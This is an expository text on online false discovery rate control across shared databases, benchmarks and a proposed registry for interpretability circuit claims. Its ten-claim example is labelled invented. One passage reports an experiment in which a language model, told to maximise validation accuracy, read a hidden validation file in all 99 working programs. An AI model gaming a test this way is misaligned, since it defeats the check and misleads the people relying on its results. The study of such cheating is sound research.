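LOND has more power than e-LOND partly because it makes a stronger assumption, that the p-values are independent or positively dependent. Reshaped LOND assumes no more than e-LOND does, and still has more power here. Xu and Ramdas are right that e-LOND makes at least as many discoveries as reshaped LOND when both start from the same e-values, but that is the wrong comparison when an exact p-value is available.

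The gap is smaller when the evidence comes from comparisons with random circuits. With 100 random circuits and the bet described at the start, a candidate under e-LOND must beat 98 of them on the first test, 99 on the tenth and all 100 on the hundredth. Under reshaped LOND with p-values, it must beat 95, 99 and 100.

Researchers who have only p-values can convert them to e-values with a function called a calibrator. A common one maps a valid p-value p to κ × p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1. The conversion can reduce power. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.001 becomes an e-value of 15.8, just short of the 16.4 that e-LOND requires on its first test, where LOND would have rejected the null hypothesis at a p-value of 0.06. A smaller κ gives larger e-values for very small p-values and smaller e-values for moderate ones. Xu and Ramdas give a calibrator with which e-LOND reproduces reshaped LOND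 exactly, so a stream that mixes p-values and e-values need not lose any power on the p-values relative to reshaped LOND.

SAFFRON uses a p-value both to decide whether to declare a discovery and to judge whether the test should count against the error budget. Zhang and colleagues show that, for uniformly distributed p-values, no conversion to an e-value can do both jobs equally well. An e-value may average at most 1 under the null hypothesis. If it is at least 1/α_t whenever the p-value is below α_t, those cases alone bring the average to 1, so it must be zero for larger p-values, even promising ones that just miss the threshold.

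Randomisation recovers some power. The researcher draws a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and requires an e-value of only U/α_t instead of 1/α_t. An e-value half as large as the original threshold then passes half the time, and the error guarantee still holds. In a drug-screening example by Xu and Ramdas, e-LOND was the least powerful of four methods and its randomised version the most powerful. *Optimal Certified Multiple Testing with E-values* (Bose and Bartroff, 2026) derives the best rule within a broad class of randomised procedures for a fixed batch of hypotheses. If 20 claims all have an e-value of 8 and the target FDR is 10%, the ordinary batch procedure, e-BH, accepts none of them because it requires 10. The optimal rule accepts all 20 with probability 0.8 and otherwise accepts none. Interpretability researchers seem unlikely to let a random draw decide whether a circuit claim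 stands.

Researchers can more easily collect more data. In the normal example, e-LOND needs about 20% more data than reshaped LOND on the tenth or hundredth test, and about 50% more than LOND. On the first test it needs twice as much as either. For IOI, where templates supply any number of prompts, the extra data is easy to collect, and stopping early on strong circuits will often offset it. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), which adds e-BH to existing methods for behaviour discovery, uses e-values for a related reason: evidence about one hypothesis is easy to combine as it accumulates. When suitable prompts are scarce, an exact p-value and reshaped LOND will make better use of them.

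## Running an error budget over a shared scientific database

A research group can run any of these procedures on its own tests, but a whole field would have to run one over tests by groups that don't coordinate and may not report everything they try. Neuroscientists and geneticists have long shared data among such groups, and some have studied what a common error budget would involve.

*Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* (Thompson, Wright and colleagues, 2020) starts with a small example. A researcher tests two relationships in one dataset and gets p-values of 0.001 and 0.04. With a Bonferroni correction for two tests, a p-value must be 0.025 or lower, so only the first relationship counts as a finding. If the researcher instead tests only the first relationship and publishes the data, and someone else tests the second, both relationships count as findings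 because each researcher ran only one test, even though the data and p-values are the same.

### 12,376 tests on one set of brain scans

Thompson and colleagues measured this effect in data from the Human Connectome Project, a public collection of brain scans and behavioural measurements from about 1,200 people. They tested whether the thickness of each of 68 regions of the cortex was related to each of 182 behavioural measures, for a total of 12,376 tests. They treated the 68 tests for each behaviour as one analysis, as if 182 groups had each published a paper.

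| Correction | Findings, analyses in random order | Findings, likely successes early |
|---|---|---|
| All 12,376 tests together | 2 | 2 |
| Each analysis alone, Bonferroni | 30 | 30 |
| Each analysis alone, Benjamini-Hochberg | 44 | 44 |
| Shared budget, alpha-spending | 0.33 | 2.58 |
| Shared budget, alpha-investing | 0.48 | 3.54 |
| Shared budget, α-debt | 2.77 | 3.49 |

The figures for shared budgets are averages over 100 orderings. Correcting each analysis alone would have led to 29 or 30 papers with a positive result, compared with two under joint correction. Thompson and colleagues attribute most of this increase to false positives, which is probably too pessimistic. Bonferroni correction limits each analysis's chance of a false finding to 5%, so on average at most about nine of the 182 papers should contain one. Correlations between the behaviours could push the number well above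 nine in a single dataset. Still, many of the extra findings may be real effects too weak to survive a correction for 12,376 tests.

Alpha-spending and alpha-investing did poorly in random order largely because both were set to stake half their remaining wealth on each analysis. By the eighth analysis, alpha-spending needed a p-value below 0.000003 to report any finding from the 68 tests, which is stricter than a Bonferroni correction for all 12,376 tests. The two behaviours with strong effects usually came much later. Thompson and colleagues point out that a field could agree to spend more slowly, but that one group ignoring the agreement would defeat it.

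Thompson and colleagues proposed the third shared budget, α-debt. It tests the i-th analysis at level 0.05/i, which is a Bonferroni correction for the number of analyses so far, and it never revises an earlier decision. It therefore always makes at least as many discoveries as a Bonferroni correction applied at the end, but its levels add up to more than 0.05. Their sum after t tests, which Thompson and colleagues call the debt ceiling, is 0.05 times the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t. This sum is an upper bound on the expected number of false discoveries, and it grows slowly, to 0.26 after 100 tests and 0.37 after 1,000.

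α-debt does not control the FWER, but if a database yields enough discoveries, the expected number of false ones is small by the standards of FDR control. If 1,000 tests yield at least eight discoveries on average, the expected number of false discoveries is less than 5% of the expected total number of discoveries. This holds regardless of how the tests depend on one another, provided nobody uses the p-values to choose the order of the tests.

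### Sharing, access and a stable error rate

Thompson and colleagues argue that no correction achieves all three of their aims for public data: researchers who collect data should be able to share them without weakening their own tests, anyone should be able to use the data with minimal restrictions, and reuse should not raise the rate of false positives.

The first aim conflicts with the third because, if the FWER may not exceed 0.05 and the researchers who collected the data test their main hypothesis at 0.05, they use up the whole error budget. Alpha-spending leaves some of the budget for later users by testing the first hypothesis at 0.025, and this stricter threshold gives the original researchers a reason to keep the data to themselves. Thompson and colleagues rate alpha-investing as compatible with sharing, but with their settings it also starts at 0.025. Controlling the FDR instead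 of the FWER lets the budget grow, but only after someone makes a discovery.

Both methods also conflict with open access. Each failed test uses up wealth that later users need, so whoever manages the data has a reason to turn away unpromising ideas. The manager also needs a time-stamped record of every test, which no one can guarantee once people can download the data. α-debt preserves the incentive to share and most of the openness, but does not keep the error rate stable. Thompson and colleagues compare three procedures and do not prove that every other one must fail, but the trade-off they describe is hard to avoid as long as the dataset stays fixed.

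### Which tests belong together

Two tests need to share an error budget only if they belong to the same statistical family, the set of tests to which one error rate applies. Statisticians have disagreed for decades about which tests belong in the same family. In an experiment with two treatments, for example, some put the tests of each treatment's effect and of their interaction in separate families because they answer different questions, while others put them all in one.

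Thompson and colleagues avoid that dispute by asking only whether reusing data creates a new family. Reuse differs from an ordinary batch of tests because the tests happen later and different people may run them. If either difference created a new family, researchers could avoid any correction by waiting before each test or dividing the tests among colleagues. Thompson and colleagues therefore suggest, as a rule of thumb, that tests which would form one family if someone ran them all at once also form one family when different people run them over several years.

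A separate question can justify a new family of tests if the researchers had good reason to ask it before they saw the data. On a strict view, they must preregister the hypothesis before the data become public. Thompson and colleagues therefore suggest a grace period in which a dataset's owners describe it and other researchers register their plans before its release. On a looser view, researchers can state a confirmatory hypothesis later, but they must explain how their question differs from those others have already tested on the data.

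Authors who can justify treating their tests as a new family get a new error budget, so they have an incentive to find a justification. False discoveries then add up across families even if each family's error rate stays at 5%, as they do when separate groups control their error rates without coordinating. A registry would have to define the families itself, before it knew which claims would benefit.

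### Unreported tests

Even with agreed families, someone has to count the tests, which is hard for a public database such as the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which covers the health of Americans. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found 341 papers that each used NHANES to link a single predictor to a health condition. Their search found an average of four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. According to *More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025), similar manuscripts have overwhelmed processes at some journals.

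Twenty-eight of the papers reported a significant link with depression, and none corrected for the other papers' tests. Suchak and colleagues corrected all 28 results together with the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, a stricter version of Benjamini-Hochberg that uses the same harmonic number as reshaped LOND. Only 13 remained significant.

That result depends entirely on the harmonic number, which is 3.9 for 28 tests. The ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would have kept all 28 links, because it compares the largest p-value with 0.05 and the largest here is 0.044. When researchers publish only results below 0.05, applying that procedure to the published p-values can never remove one, because it doesn't count the unpublished failures. If researchers had also run 100 unreported tests with large p-values, Benjamini-Hochberg would keep the same 13 links that survived the stricter correction.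 A recent NHANES survey includes more than 700 variables, and Suchak and colleagues acknowledge that counting the potential hypotheses is contentious.

Missing failures do even more damage to alpha-investing, because the wealth can only rise if the ledger records only discoveries. Suppose every claim in a field is false, and the procedure stakes half its wealth on each test, as in the ledger of six circuits. With a complete record, each failure lowers the significance level for the next test, and the expected number of false discoveries stays at or below 0.05. If groups report only their discoveries, the level stays at 0.023 until the first false discovery, which takes 43 tests on average. That discovery doubles the level to 0.046, so the next one takes only about 22 tests. After ten false discoveries, or about 130 tests on average, the level is 0.21.

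α-debt tolerates incomplete records better, because it needs only the number of earlier tests and not their results. If researchers report one test in ten, its levels are about ten times too high, but they still fall as the reports accumulate. Thompson and colleagues suggest estimating the number of unreported tests from signs of publication bias. They add that even an underestimate will reduce false positives compared with no correction at all.

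### Gaming a shared budget

A shared budget also gives groups reasons to act against one another's interests. Robertson and colleagues expect drug companies that share a clinical trial to object if one company's treatment faces a much stricter test than the others. They also expect product teams at a technology company to object when their test levels depend on other teams' results.

Groups can also piggyback on purpose, by first submitting claims that are certain to pass so that a doubtful claim faces a looser test. Under alpha-investing with half the wealth staked on each test, 20 such claims would raise the significance level for the doubtful one to about a third. Splitting a well-established claim about 20 attention heads into 20 claims about single heads would have the same effect.

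Splitting a doubtful claim helps its author in a different way. Ten versions of the claim give the author ten chances of a discovery, but most of the wealth they use up would have gone to other groups' tests. If all ten fail, the next group has almost no wealth left. Suchak and colleagues note that authors can produce more NHANES papers just by swapping predictor and outcome. They also found two papers relating the same measure of inflammation to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although data were available from 1999 to 2020. They can't tell whether these periods were chosen after seeing the results.

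Penalty weights, which Ramdas and colleagues added to alpha-investing, offer a partial defence. They reflect how important each hypothesis is, and a discovery with a small weight earns a small reward. A registry could give the 20 claims about single heads the combined weight of one ordinary claim, but someone would have to judge importance before each test. Limiting the number of tests per user is less promising because determined users can open extra accounts or work in groups, as Woodworth, Feldman and colleagues note in *The Everlasting Database* (2018).

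### Paying for tests with new data

Another approach is to charge for tests, and to use the payments to enlarge the dataset. Aharoni introduced this idea with other colleagues in 2011 under the name "quality preserving database", and Aharoni and Rosset later combined it with alpha-investing. The data stay with a manager, who handles each request as follows:

1. The user describes the test, the assumptions about the data, the size of effect to look for and the power the test should have. The user does not choose the test level or the sample size.
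2. The manager calculates the price c, the smallest number of new samples with which the test reaches that power at the level W × (1 − q^c). Here W is the current alpha-wealth and q is a fixed number slightly below 1.
3. The user supplies c new samples or the money to collect them. The manager runs the test on all the data and deducts its level from the wealth.

Aharoni and Rosset explain the principle with two researchers. Researcher A wants to detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation with 90% power at level 0.05, which requires 857 samples. Researcher B has just run another test at level 0.001, so only 0.049 remains for A. A's test then needs 863 samples for the same power. B therefore pays for six new samples, which keep A's power at 90%.

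The full scheme has to work for an unlimited number of users. With q = 0.999, a user who contributes 100 samples can use 9.5% of the remaining wealth. The wealth shrinks exponentially as the database grows, but a larger database also lets a test reach the same power at a much stricter significance level. For many standard tests, the required significance level falls at least as fast as the wealth, so the number of samples a user must contribute for a given test never exceeds a fixed limit. At this q, that holds for tests of a mean if the effect is larger than about 0.045 standard deviations. Tests for smaller effects might require larger contributions over time, although the error rate would still be under control.

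That version controls the FWER. Aharoni and Rosset also let discoveries restore the wealth, which controls the mFDR instead and greatly reduces the number of samples users must add for each test. They simulated 100 requests to a database that began with 2,000 samples, with real effects in a tenth of the tests. In the most generous variant, the number of samples required fell to zero after the first discovery and usually stayed there. It was zero from the 78th test on in all 1,000 runs. Every variant found the same average of 9.68 real effects because users specify the power they want. The average number of false discoveries rose from 0.03 with FWER control to 0.12 in the generous variant.

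This arrangement solves the problem of unreported tests, since nobody can run a test without going through the manager. It also prevents researchers from exploring the data or checking them for errors. Aharoni and Rosset therefore suggest using such a database only to replicate results. Researchers on type 2 diabetes, for instance, could jointly collect genetic data from 500 patients and 500 healthy people and keep the data hidden. A group that had found ten promising genetic variants in other data would pay to test just those ten.

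Javanmard and Montanari (2015), in *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate*, see a critical limitation in the requirement that all samples, old and new, have the same quality and come from the same distribution. Patients who join a database years later may come from other clinics, have other treatments or undergo tests on newer equipment. A hypothesis about the enlarged database then differs slightly from the one the first users tested, and the calculated power may be wrong. Circuit researchers could avoid this problem by drawing prompts from a fixed set of templates. Javanmard and Montanari also doubt that decentralised research would accept a central office that analyses everyone's data. Their own procedures need only the earlier decisions, but someone must still keep a complete list of them.

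### Users who learn from earlier answers

A quality preserving database also gives no protection against users who choose their next test after seeing earlier answers from the same data. The Everlasting Database by Woodworth and colleagues is an attempt to add that protection. Users ask for the average of some score between 0 and 1, and the server computes it on two hidden samples of equal size. If the two averages are close, the server returns one of them with a little random noise, which makes it harder for users to learn the peculiarities of the sample. If they differ too much, users have probably fitted their questions to the sample, so the server retires both samples and buys new ones three times as large. It charges any shortfall in the cost to the user whose question caused the replacement, and it can release the old samples to the public.

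The server needs no information about who asked a question or why, so users gain nothing from extra accounts or secret cooperation. The total price grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions for users whose questions don't depend on earlier answers, and roughly with the square root of that number for users who build each question on their own previous answers. The server rejects a null hypothesis if the answer is further from the null value than a fixed tolerance, which controls the FWER over the entire stream.

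The published sample requirements are far too high for most fields. With a tolerance of 0.1 and an FWER of 5%, opening the database takes about 15,800 samples. Whoever asks the first question must then supply up to 9,600 samples, and whoever asks the hundredth must supply up to 96. A single test with the same tolerance, run on its own, would take about 185. Woodworth and colleagues regard the constants behind these figures as pessimistic and expect a tighter analysis to reduce them.

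### 172,328 tests on mice

Shared budgets are easier to run when one organisation performs all the tests. Robertson and Wason distinguish databases that many independent researchers query from databases whose list of hypotheses grows as new data come in. The International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium maintains a database of the second kind. It disables the mouse's protein-coding genes one at a time and measures how the animals change.

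Robertson and colleagues applied online procedures to results from this project. An earlier study by Karp and colleagues had produced two sets of 172,328 p-values, one from testing whether disabling a gene affected a trait and the other from testing whether the effect differed between males and females. Robertson and colleagues ordered the p-values by experiment date and counted how many discoveries each procedure would have made.

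| Procedure | Effects of a gene | Differences between the sexes |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, level 0.05 | 35,575 | 20,887 |
| SAFFRON | 14,268 | 1,705 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 12,907 | 2,084 |
| ADDIS | 12,558 | 1,713 |
| LORD++ | 8,517 | 1,193 |
| Fixed level of 0.0001 | 4,158 | 969 |
| Alpha-spending | 795 | 60 |

LORD++ made more than ten times as many gene discoveries as alpha-spending and about two thirds as many as Benjamini-Hochberg, which used all the p-values at once. This record also included the failures, unlike the NHANES papers.

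The counts do not show how many discoveries are true. Genes and traits are correlated, so the FDR guarantees of these procedures do not strictly apply. SAFFRON made more discoveries than Benjamini-Hochberg for gene effects, which could reflect greater power or an excess of false discoveries like the one it produced in simulations of correlated tests.

This analysis was retrospective. In practice the consortium used the fixed level of 0.0001, which produces at most about 17 false discoveries on average in each set. That is less than half a percent of the 4,158 gene effects it found and less than 2% of the 969 sex differences. LORD++ found more because it allows up to 5% of discoveries to be false. A consortium that prefers fewer errors and a rule that is easy to remember has little reason to switch to LORD++.

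### Databases that have adopted a control

In 2013 Aharoni and Rosset wrote that no public database enforced any control of false discoveries. About a decade later, Robertson and colleagues still described using online procedures in practice as the next step, and the applications they listed were case studies. A free R package, onlineFDR, already implements most of the procedures, so a lack of software can't be the main obstacle.

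At least one shared database adopted a simpler control. The Sylvia Lawry Centre in Munich, which collects data on patients with multiple sclerosis, opened 40% of its data for exploration, kept 50% closed, and reserved the remaining 10% for mixing when new datasets arrived. A trustee tested selected findings on the closed part before publication. Daumer, Held and colleagues (2008) report in *Reducing the probability of false positive research findings by pre-publication validation* that five of the first ten projects went through this step, and four were confirmed.

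The fifth project had linked relapses to later disability. Its researchers ran eight versions of the analysis on 256 patients, and the best gave a p-value of 0.0012. On 320 patients in the closed part, the p-value was 0.109. Daumer and colleagues conclude that the policy probably prevented a false publication. The closed data would very likely have shown an effect as large as the first estimate, but could easily have missed a smaller one. The policy reduces power considerably, since an effect has to be nearly twice as large to have an 80% chance of passing both stages.

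The centre's policy deals with selection within a project, but it is not an error budget. Each validation used its own criteria, typically a 5% significance level, with no correction for the other projects. If all five findings had been false and each had been tested at 5%, the chance of at least one passing validation could have been as high as 25%.

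## Whether interpretability benchmarks and repositories could use these procedures

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Circuit researchers already have one shared evaluation with hidden test data, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). It is meant to test whether new interpretability methods improve on older ones. Its circuit localization track compares methods for finding the components and connections that a model needs for a task. Another track compares methods for finding where a model's activations store a particular variable, such as the carried digit in an addition.

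The circuit track has four tasks: IOI, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the ARC collection. Participants work on 12 combinations of these tasks with GPT-2 Small and three larger language models of up to 8 billion parameters. The organisers also trained a fifth model to contain a known circuit, so they can check directly which edges a method gets right.

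Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, give the number of examples for each task.

| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Multiple choice | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| ARC, easy | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
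| ARC, challenge | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |

Participants can download everything except the private test set. For each combination of model and task, they upload either an importance score for every component or nine circuits, which keep between 0.1% and 50% of the edges. The organisers run these on the private test set and publish the scores on a leaderboard. In a 2025 competition on the benchmark, three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track.

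Both scores are computed from faithfulness, rescaled so that a fully ablated network gets 0 and the full model gets 1. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and 0 is best.

In September 2026 the leader was MAttr, which learns in which order to add components so that circuits of every size do well. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports an average CPR of 5.6 for MAttr and 1.95 for the runner-up. A CPR of 5.6 means that MAttr's circuits favor the right answer more than five times as strongly as the model does, so they imitate the model poorly. The paper notes that overshooting at some sizes can hide low faithfulness at others, and that large circuits dominate the score. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares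 MAttr with a newer method on the public test set. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot, but the newer method did better on CMD. Summed over the 12 combinations, 1 − CMD was 9.1 for the newer method and 1.0 for MAttr, out of a possible 12.

The leaderboard ranks methods rather than testing claims about particular circuits. Mueller and colleagues chose this because faithfulness measures the quality of one circuit, and they wanted to measure the quality of the method that found it. To run an FDR procedure, the organisers would have to accept single circuits, attach a null hypothesis to each, and compute a p-value or e-value as well as a score. Readers can't currently tell which differences between scores are real. For example, on IOI in GPT-2 Small, eight of the methods that Arad and colleagues list have a CMD of 0.02 or 0.03, reported without a margin of error.

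Some tasks would also need more prompts. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a circuit gives the model's answer on at most 90% of multiple-choice prompts. A circuit that succeeds on all 50 private prompts gets a p-value of 0.005, and the most aggressive fair bet gives an e-value of 194. In the earlier e-LOND example, an e-value of 194 would be enough for the first claim but not for the tenth, which needed 411.

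The organisers could instead test claims that one method is better than another. Arora and colleagues did this within their own paper, comparing MAttr with each baseline across the benchmark's tasks and applying the Holm-Bonferroni method, a stepwise refinement of Bonferroni. But the next paper starts with a fresh error budget. Also, with 12 combinations of model and task, a two-sided test like theirs can't give a p-value below 2/4,096, or about 0.0005, even if the new method wins all 12 comparisons. LORD++ with the settings used earlier would set a threshold below that from the second test onwards, unless there had been a recent discovery.

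### Repeated use of one test set

Everyone who submits to the benchmark learns something about the same private prompts. BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025) allows two submissions a week, or 104 a year. Suppose a participant submits 104 circuits that each give the right answer 80% of the time, with independent errors. On 1,000 private IOI prompts, the best circuit will score about 83%. On the 50 multiple-choice prompts, the best will score about 93%. A participant who uses each score to design the next submission can fit the private prompts even more closely.

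Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe limits on how often participants can resubmit as a poorly understood heuristic, and propose restricting what participants learn instead. The leaderboard keeps each participant's best score so far and shows a new one only if it is better by more than a fixed margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the participant can't tell a slightly worse submission from a slightly better one. Blum and Hardt proved that the leading scores stay accurate and also tried the method on real submissions to Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions.

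The Ladder works less well when one participant holds several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a required sample size proportional to the number of accounts and to the inverse cube of the tolerated error. Ten accounts therefore require ten times as many prompts as one, and halving the tolerated error requires eight times as many.

The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues presented in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), lets analysts ask many different questions of one hidden dataset. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, has access to a training set, which the analyst can see, and a holdout set, which the analyst can't. For each question it works as follows:

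1. Compute the average the analyst wants, such as a circuit's mean faithfulness, on both sets.
2. If the two averages are close, return the one from the training set. The analyst learns almost nothing new about the holdout set.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, return the holdout average with some random noise, and reduce a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

An analyst who has not overfitted the training set rarely uses up the reusable holdout's budget. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) compares how many questions a dataset of n samples can support. The number can grow exponentially with n if no question depends on earlier answers. If questions do depend on earlier answers, the number grows linearly with n under naive reuse and with the square of n under the reusable holdout. At the quadratic rate, 1,000 IOI prompts can support 400 times as many questions that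 overfit the training set as 50 multiple-choice prompts.

Both mechanisms keep published scores close to the true ones, but neither limits the share of claims that are false. If every score is accurate to within two percentage points, a claim that one circuit beats another by one point can still easily be wrong. For IOI and arithmetic, the organisers could generate new prompts for every submission, so they wouldn't be reusing test prompts and wouldn't need the mechanisms. ARC is a fixed collection of questions, so its private test set still needs protection.

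### Public collections and collaborative reviewing

Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research, stores features, which are patterns in a model's activations that researchers hope correspond to single concepts. For many features, it shows the passages that activate them most strongly and a short explanation written by a language model. It also hosts attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another while a model answers one prompt.

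Each explanation in a public collection of features or circuits is a small claim about a model, and an attribution graph with a user's labels is close to a circuit claim. But these entries have no null hypothesis, and a user can look at twenty graphs and share only the clearest. No such collection appears to run an online FDR procedure. For explanations that software produces in bulk, the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would probably be better, since all the results are available at once.

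*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a platform that would record more of the failures. Researchers would post replications, negative results, criticisms and partial results, and could comment on and revise them at any time. Much of this material already exists, scattered across forum posts, chat servers and private messages. The platform would also track which experiments and earlier claims each claim depends on.

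Two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods made their results impossible to compare. A procedure that controls the false discovery rate (FDR) would not have resolved the dispute, because both groups could have been right to reject their null hypotheses. A platform where others could rerun both analyses might have resolved it sooner.

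Such a platform would still fall short of a test registry because people would choose what to post and when. The number of failures would remain unknown, and claims would not be assigned a place in the stream before they were tested. Lan and colleagues focus more on guidelines than on error rates. They suggest, among other things, running a method on random models and reporting the cases where it fails, both of which would improve the p-values that a registry received.

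### Pipelines that log every test

Unreported tests are easier to prevent when one program runs every experiment. Karen Sargsyan's *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (November 2025) describes such a pipeline. A language model proposes ways to improve a classifier and writes the code. A separate program, which the language model cannot alter, holds the validation data, runs the statistical test and sets its significance level with an early version of LORD. The testing function always updates the error budget, so every test that returns a result is recorded. Each hypothesis also gets its own portion of the validation data, because the language model proposes new hypotheses after seeing earlier results.

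In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, of which a tenth were true effects, testing everything at level 0.05 gave an FDR of 41% and found 64% of the effects. The pipeline's rule gave an FDR of 1.1% and found 29% of the effects. The rule was much stricter than its 5% target required, partly because it began with only a tenth of α as wealth and, like LORD++, reserved most of that for later tests. Sargsyan also proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that the rule controls the mFDR.

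LORD does little to control false discoveries when the p-values are invalid, as an experiment on a small public wine dataset shows. The pipeline's original test compared classifiers on thirty overlapping portions of the data and treated them as independent. In simulations, this test rejected true null hypotheses 37% of the time at a nominal level of 5%. On the wine data, it gave three of five hypotheses p-values below 0.0001, small enough for LORD to accept them as discoveries. A valid test on separate data gave p-values between 0.125 and 1 and no discoveries. Some of the effects may still be real, since the valid test had little data for each hypothesis. On a larger artificial dataset, the pipeline with the valid test found all three real improvements and accepted neither of the two false ones.

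Sargsyan also tested whether a language model would cheat. When the instructions rewarded only validation accuracy and encouraged the model to load any data it could find, all 99 of its working programs read the hidden validation file. When the same programs ran in a sandbox without the file, none succeeded. With ordinary instructions, the model never tried to read the file. The main pipeline does not yet use the sandbox, and nothing in the design stops the model from choosing a weak baseline that any new classifier would beat. The equivalent for circuits would be choosing weak random circuits for comparison.

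In November 2026, Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied FDR control to a problem closer to interpretability. Their paper, *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, is about agents that look for patterns in a model's outputs, such as dishes for which it writes longer recipes in French than in English. Existing agents use their own judgement to decide whether a pattern is real. The researchers estimated how often these agents were wrong by retesting each reported pattern with 100 new queries. Across five tasks, the agents' FDR ranged from 0.4 to 1.

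The researchers then gave each agent half of its queries for exploring and used the other half to test what it had found. They converted the resulting p-values to e-values and applied e-BH with a target FDR of 10%. This brought the FDR close to the target, though it remained higher on some tasks, possibly because agents proposed hypotheses too vague to test properly. True discoveries fell by 36% on average.

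Some of that loss comes from having to fix the number of hypotheses in advance. If a budget allows 100 hypotheses and ten become discoveries, e-BH at 10% requires an e-value of 100 from each. If the agent tests only 40, the requirement could drop to 40, but an agent that decides when to stop by looking at its results could exploit this. Madras and colleagues designed DISCO to prevent that. The part of the agent that chooses the next hypothesis receives only whether earlier e-values were low, medium or high, and DISCO stops querying a hypothesis once its e-value reaches 50 or after three rounds. With these restrictions, e-BH can use the number of hypotheses actually tested, after a small adjustment to the target. DISCO made more true discoveries than a version with a fixed maximum and still controlled the FDR.

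DISCO makes its decisions only when the query budget runs out. Madras and colleagues argue that the main advantages of online procedures, immediate decisions and unlimited streams, are of no use in that setting. The same is true of a circuit search that runs overnight and whose results are read in the morning. A circuit search needs online control only if people act on its results while it runs, or if many searches contribute to a common literature over several years.

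### A registry for circuit claims

A benchmark organisation could combine these ideas in a registry for claims from researchers and pipelines. The following version uses e-values because they let groups continue one another's tests and allow any dependence between claims.

1. **Claim.** The author uploads the exact model weights, the circuit's edges and the templates that define the task.
2. **Null hypothesis.** The host chooses a rival circuit with the same number of edges. It is the best one on record or, for a new task, the best that standard search methods find on separate prompts. The null hypothesis is that the author's circuit is no more likely than the rival to give the model's answer.
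3. **Registration.** The claim receives a permanent place in the stream before anyone tests it. The host publishes the result even if the claim fails, and withdrawing a claim does not free its place.
4. **Prompts.** The host then draws 400 fresh prompts, picking a template at random for each.
5. **E-value.** Starting from 1, the host multiplies the e-value by 1.2 whenever only the author's circuit gives the model's answer and by 0.8 whenever only the rival does. All other prompts leave it unchanged. The host does this once with mean ablation and once with patching, and uses the smaller result.
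6. **Decision.** The host plans for 200 claims with equal shares of a 10% FDR budget. A claim becomes a discovery when its e-value reaches 2,000/r, where r is the number of discoveries including that claim.
7. **Replication.** Anyone may pay for another 400 prompts on a claim that has not passed, and the host continues from the old e-value. Replications of a discovery start again from 1, and the host shows their results beside it. A test of the same circuit in a different model needs a new place.

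The bet is fair because, under the null hypothesis, the rival wins at least as often as the author's circuit. The smaller of the two e-values is a valid test of whether the circuit wins under both kinds of ablation, just as the largest p-value is a valid test of whether a circuit passes every declared analysis. Fixing the ablation methods also removes the choice that preregistration alone cannot control.

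The decision rule is online e-BH with equal shares, so a claim that failed earlier can still become a discovery. Failed claims do not raise the requirement for later ones, so alpha-death can't occur in this stream. One group could still fill the 200 places with weak claims, so the host would have to ration them. When the places run out, the host has to open a new family with a new budget and tell readers that the error rates of the two families do not combine.

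Planning for 200 claims makes the first requirement strict, but evidence accumulates quickly. A circuit that wins three quarters of the prompts on which the two differ needs about 94 such prompts to reach 2,000, compared with about 37 for an ordinary single test at level 0.05.

### Ten invented claims

Suppose the first ten claims give the following results. Wins and losses come from the ablation method that gave the smaller e-value, and the required e-value is the one that applied when the host first tested the claim.

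| Claim | Wins | Losses | E-value | Required | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 30 | 16,600 | 2,000 | yes |
| 2 | 41 | 39 | 0.29 | 1,000 | no |
| 3 | 70 | 28 | 675 | 1,000 | later |
| 4 | 22 | 60 | below 0.001 | 1,000 | no |
| 5 | 85 | 25 | 20,300 | 1,000 | yes |
| 6 | 64 | 36 | 38 | 500 | after replication |
| 7 | 40 | 44 | 0.08 | 500 | no |
| 8 | 58 | 52 | 0.36 | 500 | no |
| 9 | 75 | 29 | 1,340 | 500 | yes |
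| 10 | 54 | 30 | 23 | 400 | no |

Claim 3 fails at first. When claim 5 becomes the second discovery, the requirement for a third discovery drops to 667, and claim 3 passes without another experiment.

Claim 7 has 95 wins and 20 losses under mean ablation, which gives an e-value of about 384,000. Under patching, it loses slightly more often than it wins, so it fails. An author free to choose the ablation method could have published it as one of the strongest results in the field.

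Claim 8 concerns the same circuit as claim 1, but in a copy of the model trained from a different random seed. The result is no evidence that the circuit is better than its rival in the retrained model, but claim 1 remains a discovery about the original weights.

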